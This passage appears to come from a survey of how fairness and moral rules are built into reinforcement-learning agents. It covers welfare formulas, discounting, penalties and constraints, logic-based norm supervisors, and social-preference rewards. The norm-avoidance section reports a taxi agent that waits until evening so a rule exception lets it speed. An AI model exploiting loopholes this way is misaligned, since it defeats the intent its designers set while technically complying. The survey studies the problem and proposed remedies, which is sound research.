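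Engineers sometimes add a constant for a different reason, to keep a single zero from making the whole product zero. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses an offset of 5 in tests that include Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The measure helped distinguish two groups of agents with nearly equal harvests. One group picked 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65, while the other picked 1,353 and had a Nash welfare of 270 because it divided them much more evenly. But when the researchers used the same measure to choose the settings for one of the learning methods, the winning settings left one agent with nothing, a result that a plain product would have scored as zero.

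### Fair chances and fair outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging over them. Suppose one option gives two people either (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on a fair coin flip, and the other gives them (4, 4) for certain.

| | Coin | Sure thing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin applied to expected welfare | 5 | 4 |
| Expected value of maximin | 0 | 4 |

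Each person expects 5 from the coin, so the coin scores higher if the designer averages over the flip before applying maximin. But someone gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the sure thing scores higher if the designer applies maximin before averaging. The order makes no difference for the utilitarian sum.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, averaging first is called the *scalarised expected returns* criterion, and applying the formula first is called the *expected scalarised returns* criterion. The names are easy to confuse, and the 2026 paper by Siddique, Li and Cao uses the wrong one for Fan and colleagues' method.

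Economists have argued about the same choice for decades, under the names *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it). In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem with a case much like this one. If two patients need the only kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Jones. A criterion based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two methods, because either way one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't.

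According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015), each approach has a drawback: the *ex ante* approach relaxes rationality, and the *ex post* approach fails the Pareto principle, which favours whatever everyone prefers. In the table, the *ex post* planner fails it by refusing the coin toss even though both people expect more from it. An *ex ante* planner who thinks a toss better than either result has a reason to toss again once the coin has landed. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer found a similar inconsistency in a three-state environment, where the best policy from the start prescribes a move that is no longer best when the agent gets there.

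In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) defends a criterion that avoids some of these problems. For each outcome, the planner finds the equal level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then averages those levels. If the planner uses the geometric mean to find the equal level, a coin toss that gives everybody 1 or everybody 9 is worth 5, so the planner prefers it to a sure 4 for everyone, as everyone would. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is still worth 0, because the geometric mean of each outcome is 0.

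Fan and colleagues replace the geometric mean with a sum of logarithms because the sum is more stable to compute. This does not change the ranking of sure outcomes, but it can change the ranking of gambles. An agent that maximised the expected sum of logarithms would value the toss between 1 and 9 for everybody at only 3 each, so it would choose a sure 4 instead.

People's own choices do not settle the matter. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), subjects choosing beforehand most often took the option that was fair *ex ante*, but the paper is mainly about how such choices reverse.

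The dispute matters less when a policy affects the same people repeatedly. Kim, Moondra and colleagues recommend averaging first when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate, and applying the formula first when a single run matters. If the same two people face the coin 100 times, the one who ends up worse off gets about 460 on average, compared with 400 from the sure thing, so both criteria favour the coin. If each toss concerns a new pair of people, half of them still get nothing. The order still matters in recent theoretical work. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) judges an algorithm by the welfare of the sequence of events that actually happens. *Fair Prophets* (2026), on dividing a budget before later needs are known, finds that the two orders lead to sharply different outcomes and algorithms.

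The choice also affects what the agent must remember. Suppose chance gives one of ten people a unit of welfare, and the agent can then give a unit to all but one of them. An agent that remembers who was lucky leaves that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. An agent without memory has to guess, and nine times out of ten somebody ends up with nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.1. But if it guesses at random, everyone's expected welfare is 1, so averaging first gives both agents a perfect score. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer proved that when the designer averages first, some policy without memory is always among the best, though it may have to make random choices.

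Judging each outcome also makes the best solution harder to compute. Fan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof uses the problem of dividing indivisible objects among people. A designer who averages first can treat a 50% chance of getting a piano as half a piano, which makes the problem much easier.

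### Training agents on Gini and Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of what each person has received. For each possible action, it adds an estimate of what each person will receive afterward, then picks the action with the highest welfare. They tested it on a simulated taxi that must choose among several routes. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. The agent trained on a weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no weights they tried made it serve every route.

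In a 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to Gini welfare. In the tests with two species, four roads and 16 computers, the adapted versions generally had higher Gini scores and more even results than the originals. They also had lower total species densities and longer average waiting times, as expected when the objective takes distribution into account.

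*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, which avoids learning fairness through trial and error when the errors would affect real people. In one test, the data were 300 runs by an agent moving at random through a maze with three goals, each rewarding a different "person". Equality was measured with Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same and 1/3 when one of three gets everything. Training for the highest total gave a total of 0.086 and an index of 0.500. Training for Nash welfare gave a total of 0.082, about 5% lower, and an index of 0.996, which is near-perfect equality.

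The paper also shows why maximizing a weighted sum may not produce the same policy, even with ideal weights. One action gives two people payoffs of 1 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 1. The policy that maximizes Nash welfare takes the first action about 58% of the time. With the weights that match this solution, both actions have the same weighted sum, so the agent has no reason to prefer that mix to any other, or to mix at all.

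In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make an already trained agent fairer. They leave its policy unchanged and train a second network to estimate how much each action will add to Gini welfare, given what everyone has received so far. When the agent acts, the method raises the probability of actions with high estimates.

It worked well with the otters and abalone, where the adjusted agents had the highest minimum populations. The results were much weaker in a farming simulation with four crops as the "users". The table gives the figures for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

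| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 |
| Standard PPO, adjusted after training | 804 | 0.03 |

The adjustment increased the total but did almost nothing for the worst-off crop. Training on Gini welfare helped that crop a great deal with PPO, but the crop's reward stayed at 0.05 or less with the other two algorithms tested. Training on a fair formula therefore does not guarantee that the agent will act fairly, because the algorithm may never find the policy that scores highest under the formula.

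The paper also mixes up the two criteria. It argues that fairness requires averaging first, but its method builds on its central theorem, which concerns the expected welfare of each outcome. In the choice between the coin and the sure thing, the two criteria can lead to opposite actions.

Some researchers leave the choice of formula to others. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a range of compromises from teachers with conflicting preferences and reports their Gini welfare, but treats which compromise is fair as a normative question outside its scope.

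### People who come later

Engineers usually choose the discount factor γ for technical reasons. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer used discounting because it makes learning easier, and their traffic controller did about as well with γ = 0.99 as with 0.99999. The choice is fairly harmless at a junction, but if an agent manages a fishery, many of the later rewards go to people who are not yet born, and γ determines how much their welfare counts.

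The effect of discounting depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99 and yearly steps, welfare a century from now has 37% of the weight of welfare today. With daily steps, welfare one year from now has less than 3%.

The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". On this view, counting people's welfare for less because of when they are born is as unjustified as doing so because of where they are born. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government discounted welfare by 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. William Nordhaus used 1.5% and recommended slower cuts in emissions. Welfare a century from now counts 90% as much as welfare today at Stern's rate, and 23% as much at Nordhaus's.

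Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match how people save and invest. Critics reply that these decisions show how people weigh their own future, and that the unborn take no part in them. Kenneth Arrow defended some discounting because, without it, a small benefit that lasts for ever would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now, and he thought morality does not demand that much of them. Undiscounted totals over an endless future can also be infinite, which makes them useless for comparing policies. Fan and colleagues' proof that their algorithm settles on stable estimates also requires discounting, with γ below 1.

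Another reason economists often give for discounting is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. This justifies discounting money, but a reward that measures welfare already includes that effect, and a lower γ would count it twice. The risk that nobody will be alive to benefit is a better reason, but the designer can put that risk into the model of the environment, where others can check the estimate.

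Maximising the average reward per step over an endless future avoids discounting, but it gives no weight to the people alive now, because even a fifty-year famine has no effect on that average. Setting γ to 1 over a fixed period gives equal weight to everyone within the period and none to anyone after it. A designer who needs a lower γ to make training work can still compare the trained policies by their undiscounted welfare over several periods, to see whether discounting changes which policy is best.

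## Rules and duties as penalties, constraints and priorities

A welfare formula lets an agent accept a loss in one place for a larger gain elsewhere. Most duties are less flexible. For example, a delivery robot with a duty to keep off private land shouldn't cross it just to save a few minutes. To encode such a duty, designers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, limit the expected number of violations, rank the duty strictly above the task, or use a logic program to check actions against the rules.

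Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for taking a forbidden shortcut and 4 for taking the permitted route. In the table, R is the expected task reward and N is the expected number of violations.

| Method | Rule the agent follows | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty p | Maximise R − pN | Lawful route if p is above 6 |
| Limit d | Maximise R, provided N is at most d | With d = 0.1, the shortcut on one trip in ten |
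| Strict priority | Make N as small as possible, then maximise R | Lawful route |
| Logical filter | Maximise R using only actions the rules allow | Lawful route |

### Sizing a penalty

With a penalty of p, the shortcut is worth 10 − p, so the robot takes the lawful route if p is more than 6. If the monitoring system detects only half of the violations, the expected penalty is p/2, and p must be more than 12. If the penalty also arrives ten steps late and the discount factor is 0.9, it has only 35% of its original weight, so p must be more than about 34.

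Penalties work with any learning algorithm, and the designer can penalize serious violations more heavily than trivial ones. One example is the penalty for defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. But a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If an urgent parcel makes the shortcut worth 20, a penalty of 7 no longer deters the robot. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that if the task reward has no upper limit, no penalty can guarantee compliance. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it raises a negative reward to zero and adds no further penalty for a second violation.

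A very large penalty can instead keep the robot in the depot. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of straying onto private land by accident even on the lawful route. With a penalty of 1,000, that route is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the robot does better by staying put. In this example any penalty between about 6 and 400 works, but a designer who doesn't know the rewards and risks in advance can easily choose one outside that range.

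### Limits and strict priorities

A limit on violations turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total of violations at or below d. With d = 0.1 per trip, the robot earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 on average. A common way to solve such problems is to adjust a penalty during training, raising it when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. Here the penalty settles around 6, where the two routes are equally good. As with the ideal weights for Nash welfare, a penalty fixed at that value would not by itself produce the right mix of routes.

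The designer of a constraint sets a limit on the number of violations, and that limit keeps its meaning if someone rescales the task reward. But the robot has an incentive to use its whole allowance, and an average of one trespass in ten trips may mean that the same landowner suffers every time. An allowance also makes little sense for a duty such as not killing.

Under a strict priority, the agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest task reward. The drawback is that even the smallest difference in expected violations overrides any difference in reward, even if it is only an error in the agent's estimates. Alcaraz therefore tests a version with a tolerance margin. In one example, action A has no expected violations and a reward of 10, B has 1 expected violation and a reward of 20, and C has 0.2 expected violations and a reward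 of 15. The strict agent picks A, while an agent with a margin of 0.3 also considers C and picks it for its higher reward.

### The smallest weight that works

*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) gives each norm a condition under which it applies and a punishment for breaking it. It represents a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms and a score for praiseworthy actions. The agent's reward is the task reward, minus the punishments, plus the praise scores.

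In their test, two agents walk in opposite directions along a street where a piece of rubbish blocks the way. An agent can throw the rubbish ahead and risk hurting the other, wait and push it aside safely, or take it to a bin. The punishment for throwing it at someone and the bonus for using the bin are both 10.

| Reward | Episodes in which someone got hurt | Episodes in which the rubbish ended in a bin | Average time steps |
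|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 63% | 13% | 3.68 |
| Task and punishment | 0% | 45% | 4.05 |
| Task, punishment and bonus | 0% | 100% | 4.08 |

The punishment stopped the violence but left the agents indifferent between the bin and the side of the street. Civility slowed each agent by about 0.4 time steps, or 11%.

The researchers chose the two tens by hand. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, includes a method, first published with the same colleagues in 2021, for computing how much weight the moral rewards need. In the simplest example, an agent earns 10 for arriving quickly after throwing the rubbish, or 5 for arriving later after using the bin. The moral reward is −1 for throwing and 1 for using the bin. If the moral reward has weight w, using the bin is better when 5 + w > 10 − w, so w must be above 2.5.

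The full method, called ethical embedding, has three steps:

1. From a complete model of the environment, compute the policies that are best for at least one value of w.
2. Among these, find the policy with the fewest punishments and the most praise.
3. Find the value of w above which this policy beats all the others in every state.

In a version of the street game with one learning agent, three policies survive the first step.

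| Policy | Task return | Punishments | Praise | Best if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Push it aside safely | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The total for throwing is 4.67 − 10w, which falls below 2.27 when w passes 0.24. The total for the bin is 0.59 + 2.4w, which rises above 2.27 when w passes 0.7. Any weight above 0.7 works. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) suggests 0.71, a low weight chosen to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

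They also prove that a suitable weight always exists in a finite environment if some policy achieves both the fewest punishments and the most praise. Every other policy earns less moral reward than this ethical one, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, a single weight can be large enough to rule out all the others. No policy achieves both if, for instance, an agent can reach the bin only by throwing the rubbish at someone.

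The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so an agent that has not finished learning may still throw things. The weight is also specific to one environment. Doubling the task rewards would double the threshold to 1.4.

The method also raises a moral difficulty because it effectively makes supererogatory acts compulsory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe these acts as good to do but not bad to omit, yet their ethical policy has to perform as many of them as possible. A weight of 0.24 is enough to enforce the duty, and the rest of the weight enforces the praiseworthy act.

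### A logic program as judge or filter

All these methods assume that the designer can tell which actions are violations. Traffic law shows why that may be hard. A driver must not proceed at a red light, which includes turning right, but some places allow a right turn if it is safe. Someone must then define "safe", for example as keeping at least a metre from other objects. Listing every forbidden action in every state would take far too long.

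*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) writes such rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission in which exceptions can override rules. These rules are precise enough for a theorem prover, unlike the written rules that developers give language models. At each step, a program called the normative supervisor uses the rules and the facts of the current state to derive which actions are forbidden. It can then restrict the agent to the permitted actions, or to the least bad ones if all are forbidden. Alternatively, it can give the agent a fixed penalty during training for each forbidden action it takes, which Neufeld calls norm-guided reinforcement learning.

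Neufeld proves that the size of this penalty does not affect which policies have the fewest violations, since doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty. Under a strict priority, the designer can therefore use a penalty of any size. But if the agent adds the penalty to its task reward, the designer still has to find a large enough weight for it.

The test was a game of Pac-Man on a 5 × 3 grid, with one ghost worth 200 points when eaten. The rules required Pac-Man to be benevolent, stated that eating a person is not benevolent, and counted a blue ghost as a person. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. The agents with a judge used either a weighted sum or a strict priority, and both versions had identical results.

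| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary agent with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Agent trained with judge | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Agent trained with judge, plus filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter prevented violations but made the ordinary agent play badly, because the agent had not learned to plan around the rules. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it detects that a road is private only when it reaches the gate. Training with the judge taught the agent to plan, but about a sixth of the violations remained. Only the agent with both the training and the filter played well and avoided violations, apart from eating one ghost in an accidental collision.

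When Neufeld added a rule that explicitly permitted eating the ghost, agents trained with the judge went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game. This is good evidence that the written rules, not a side effect of training, had made the agents eat fewer ghosts.

### Arguments about exceptions

Neufeld's rules have a single author, but the people affected by an agent may disagree about when a rule applies. Alcaraz gives each stakeholder a model, called an avatar, that contains the stakeholder's arguments and the facts that trigger them. In one example, a rule forbids a taxi from stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar contains the argument that taxis are exempt, and the police avatar contains the counterargument that the exemption doesn't apply if there is a parking space nearby.

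An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other standing arguments defeat all its attackers. If there is a parking space nearby, the police argument defeats the exemption, so the ban stands and stopping is a violation. If the arguments end in deadlock, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders determines the outcome, so whoever writes the ranking settles some of the hardest disputes in advance.

The agent learns two estimates for each action, the expected reward and the expected violations, and gives strict priority to avoiding violations. Suppose a customer is waiting for a taxi on a city street with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a parking space close by. Stopping on the road is worth 100 and driving on at 70 km/h is worth 80, but both are violations. Of the permitted actions, driving at 50 is worth 60 and driving at 30 is worth 40, so the taxi drives at 50. After training, the operator can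 remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments private, and can reconnect them to investigate an accident.

Alcaraz trained taxis for two million steps on a 10 × 10 grid, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Delivering a passenger earned a reward of 100, minus small deductions for time. The highest possible reward without a violation was 79, and the trained taxi earned 77 with no violations. It lost 2 points because it couldn't predict exactly when morning would end. In a version with an extra reward for picking up the passenger, the taxi earned 140.5, the highest possible reward without a violation. In another version, random interventions reinstated the speed limit 10% of the time when an exception would have applied, and the taxi kept to the limit.

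A fourth grid had one shortcut, which crossed a single pavement tile. The taxi with strict priority avoided it, and a taxi with a tolerance of one violation took it for a higher reward. The agent applies this tolerance afresh at every step, so in a grid with more shortcuts it might commit a violation at each of them. A limit on total violations would stop it after the first.

The experiments show that an agent can learn rules with layered exceptions. They compared only the strict and tolerant taxis, so they did not test whether strict priority works better than a well-chosen penalty.

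### Conflicting duties and second-best duties

When two duties conflict, Neufeld's logic applies the stronger one and treats the action as fully compliant. This seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but wrong if the agent caused the conflict. A robot that promises two deliveries at the same time, at opposite ends of town, can keep the more important promise and get no penalty for breaking the other, so it has no incentive to stop making such promises. Neufeld suggests a smaller penalty for the overridden duty in such cases, but does not say how to tell them apart from cases where the agent is blameless.

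As Alcaraz points out, a filter that allows only permitted actions can also lead an agent into a situation where it cannot avoid a serious violation, even though a minor violation earlier would have prevented it. An agent that estimates future violations can avoid this, but it has to compare violations of different kinds. The basic version of Alcaraz's agent counts all violations equally, so it would commit one serious violation to avoid two trivial ones. The thesis suggests weighting or ranking the norms instead.

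Some duties arise only when the agent breaks another, such as the duty to apologise for a broken promise. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm made the problem they pose famous in 1963. If the second duty comes later, the designer can record the first violation in the state. Neufeld's method fails when both duties apply to the same choice. Suppose a care robot ought to call a nurse and, if it doesn't, ought to alert a relative. Because it can do only one thing at a time, everything except calling the nurse is forbidden under the method's logic. Alerting the relative therefore gets the same penalty as doing nothing.

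A penalty of 1 for each broken duty would fix this example, since the agent would be penalized 1 for alerting the relative and 2 for doing nothing. Neufeld also proposes graded penalties, but says it remains to be seen whether an agent can learn to handle such cases without further help from the supervisor.

### Norm avoidance

In the experiment where the taxi earned 140.5, it sped in a way Alcaraz had not intended. The rules allowed a taxi to speed if it was running late, and counted a taxi with a passenger in the evening as late. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, so the taxi waited until evening, picked up its passenger and drove fast. This broke no rule, so even an infinite penalty for violations would not have prevented it.

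Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It requires that an exception has switched off a norm and that the agent then acts against the norm. The definition recognises two excuses:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal that complies with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception while pursuing a legitimate goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal without triggering it.

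Alcaraz must mean that either excuse is enough, although the definition literally requires both. In the thesis's first test case, a car drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road, and Alcaraz counts this as correct.

To apply the definition, the agent has to know whether it triggered the exception. Alcaraz holds it responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. All three proposed remedies put violations first and task reward last, and differ in what comes between:

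- *Lex* avoids acting against norms that the agent itself has switched off.
- *Lex-C* does the same, then tries to reach as many goals as possible, and then prefers routes that comply even with norms that no longer apply.
- *Lex-O* works like Lex-C but accepts the second excuse.

Alcaraz compared them on six small environments without randomness. In one, a tram may speed only if it is behind schedule, so it can wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six environments. Lex was correct in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six.

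Lex-C and Lex-O differ over a single disputed case. A household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it takes less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. It takes less so that its neighbours can have more, which also allows it to buy cheap grid electricity and store it. Alcaraz thinks the household should both take less and buy the cheap electricity, but concedes that anyone who disagrees should prefer Lex-C. The household would behave the same way if it cared only about the cheap electricity, so a behavioural test can't settle whether this is avoidance.

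Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to label the goals. Alcaraz built the six cases around the definition, so they are a weak test of how the remedies would work elsewhere. None of the remedies covers two agents that trigger exceptions for each other. A designer could instead rewrite the exception so that it covers only delays the tram did not cause. Alcaraz doubts that careful drafting will catch every loophole, which is probably true, but rewriting an exception takes little effort and can fix the loopholes that testing reveals.

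### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Strict priority is the closest thing in code to moral absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolutism gives no sensible guidance when the facts are uncertain. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot the skier. The absolutist in this example may kill a murderous attacker to save the ten, but may never kill an innocent person. Nobody can be certain what the skier intends. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the absolutist can never use lethal force to defend anyone.

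The delivery robot has the same problem. If every trip carries some risk of trespassing and staying in the depot carries none, a robot that gives strict priority to avoiding trespass never leaves, even if the parcel contains urgent medicine. An infinite penalty for trespassing would have the same effect.

An absolutist could reply by setting a threshold, such as permitting shooting if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Jackson and Smith object that such a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The threshold permits shooting either one, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%.

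Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that duties of this kind are owed to each person separately, so risks to different people should not be added together. On their view, both shots are permissible. This reply is harder to accept when there are many skiers. With 100 such skiers, the agent is about 98% likely to kill at least one innocent person and would kill four on average, though it would also save 1,000 lives. Risks to the same person still have to be added up. A robot with a 0.1% chance of injuring a particular pedestrian each day stays well below a 5% threshold on any one day, but has about a 31% chance of injuring that pedestrian over a year.

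An absolutist could instead limit the total risk of a whole course of action. The agent may then shoot the first skier but not the second, and ten people die because their case came second. The limit also depends on how one counts agents. Two marksmen could each shoot one skier, and a company could double its permitted risk by replacing one robot with two.

Any fixed threshold also creates an odd jump, because the agent may shoot to save one person just below it but may not shoot to save a million just above it. Raising the threshold with the number of lives at stake removes the jump, but the prohibition is then no longer absolute, since it gives way when enough lives are at stake.

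For a machine, the most defensible version is probably a limit on the total risk it imposes on each person over its whole period of use. Such a limit protects the pedestrian from many small risks adding up and still lets the robot leave the depot. But the designer has to choose the limit, and a reasonable choice depends partly on how much good the machine does. Absolutists wanted to rule out this kind of trade-off.

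## Rewards taken from psychology and behavioural economics

Psychologists and behavioural economists have studied how people weigh their own interests against other people's, often in games played for money, and have summarised the results in short formulas. These formulas already assign a number to each outcome, so a designer can use them as rewards with little change. Doing so assumes that people's behaviour is worth imitating, whereas welfare formulas and duties start from a view of how an agent ought to act.

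### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they are behind and when they are ahead. In a group of N players with payoffs r, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players. The weight α, often called envy, applies to the amounts by which others are ahead. The weight β, or guilt, applies to the amounts by which player i is ahead.

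In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator is worth 4 − 4β and cooperating is worth 3, so cooperating is better once β exceeds 0.25. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −4α and defecting is worth 1, so defecting is better however much guilt the player feels. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.16, a player cooperates only if the other player is at least 62% likely to do the same.

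*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the formula to games that unfold over time. Players pick apples at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would apply the guilt penalty whenever an agent picked one. The researchers instead compared running totals in which older apples gradually count for less. If the totals shrink by 5% per step, a lead of one apple reduces the agent's total reward by 20β, so the weights are not comparable with those in a one-shot game.

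They tested groups of five agents in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, and in Harvest, where apples regrow faster near other apples and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Selfish agents did badly in both.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, with two of the five agents regularly clearing waste | Small improvement |
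| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent, but heavy losses to fines |

Cleaning reduces the guilt penalty because it produces apples for others. The envy penalty gives agents a reason to fine those who are ahead. With α = 5, the value that worked best, fining an agent who is far ahead reduces the envy penalty by up to 5/4 × 50 = 62.5, while the agent imposing the fine loses 1 reward. The fines discouraged overharvesting as it happened. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the formula helped mainly by alerting agents early to long-term damage. Agents with the guilt penalty were also easy to exploit, so cooperation required most of the group to have the same reward function.

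### Social value orientation and empathy

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferred division of resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent's utility is

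own reward − k × |target angle − observed angle|

A target of 0° is selfish, 45° favours equal shares and 90° is altruistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 45° and defecting on a cooperator gives 0°. With angles in degrees, an agent with a 45° target gets a reward of 4 − 45k for that defection and 3 for mutual cooperation, so it cooperates with a cooperator if k is above 1/45.

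The angle depends on how rewards are shared, not on their total. Mutual defection also gives 45°, so it meets an equal-shares target just as well as mutual cooperation does. An altruistic agent can move closer to 90° by reducing its own reward, even if nobody else gains.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing groups of five to play Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. In some populations all agents shared one target angle, and in others the angles were mixed. In the table, an equality score of 1 means every agent received the same reward.

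| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists had the highest total in Harvest, but a few of them collected most of it. Because every agent's reward favoured leaving the apples to others, most agents did the work and a few mainly ate the apples.

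The evidence is weak for McKee and colleagues' view that diversity explains the better results of mixed populations. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the high Cleanup score may be due to the average angle rather than the mix. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population share, mixing made little difference to the totals. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) later found that mixed orientations produce varied behaviour across a wider range of incentives. Agents that learned to respond to this variety sometimes coped better with unfamiliar partners.

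An empathy-based reward takes a simpler approach and adds a share of the other player's reward to the agent's own:

own reward + e × other's reward

The agent's reward against a cooperator is 3 + 3e for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Against a defector, it is 4e for cooperating and 1 + e for defecting. So the agent cooperates in both cases if e is above 1/3. Unlike the altruist with a 90° target, it gets no reward for merely making itself worse off.

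In a game, the agent can read the other player's reward from the score. Elsewhere it has to infer how people feel from their words or faces, and it may learn to make people smile without making them better off. Human empathy is also only a partial guide to need. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants who imagined a sick child's feelings were more willing to move that child up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need.

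### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull call someone with the weighted utility described earlier *homo moralis*. This utility gives weight w to the payoff the person would get if everyone did the same and 1 − w to their actual payoff. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4(1 − w) + w, or 4 − 3w. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1. In both cases cooperating is better exactly when w exceeds 1/3. An agent with w above 1/3 therefore keeps cooperating with a known defector, and earns 0 each time. The empathetic agent has the same threshold, so we cannot tell from this game which of the two rewards an agent has.

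*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* takes estimates for human players from earlier experiments, which combine an envy of 0.16, a guilt of 0.24 and a moral weight of 0.10. Against a player who is certain to cooperate, defecting would be worth 3.04 with guilt alone and 3.7 with the moral weight alone, both more than the 3 from cooperating. Guilt and the moral weight together reduce the value of defecting to 2.74, so cooperating is better.

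The same paper used the *homo moralis* formula to fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers generated 400 versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and computed the best strategy in each for w = 0.5. They then trained the model to imitate answers that reasoned step by step to that strategy. They trained a second model on answers computed with w = 0. The formula determined the answers the models imitated, but neither model received a reward during training.

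The table shows how often people and models cooperated across six test games.

| | Moving first | Second, after cooperation | Second, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o trained on self-interest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained on *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Moral training barely changed average cooperation rates, because the original model already cooperated almost every time, but it made the model more sensitive to payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while defecting on a cooperator gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation, so *homo moralis* defects after the first player cooperates. The trained model cooperated in that situation only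 32% of the time, compared with 90% before training.

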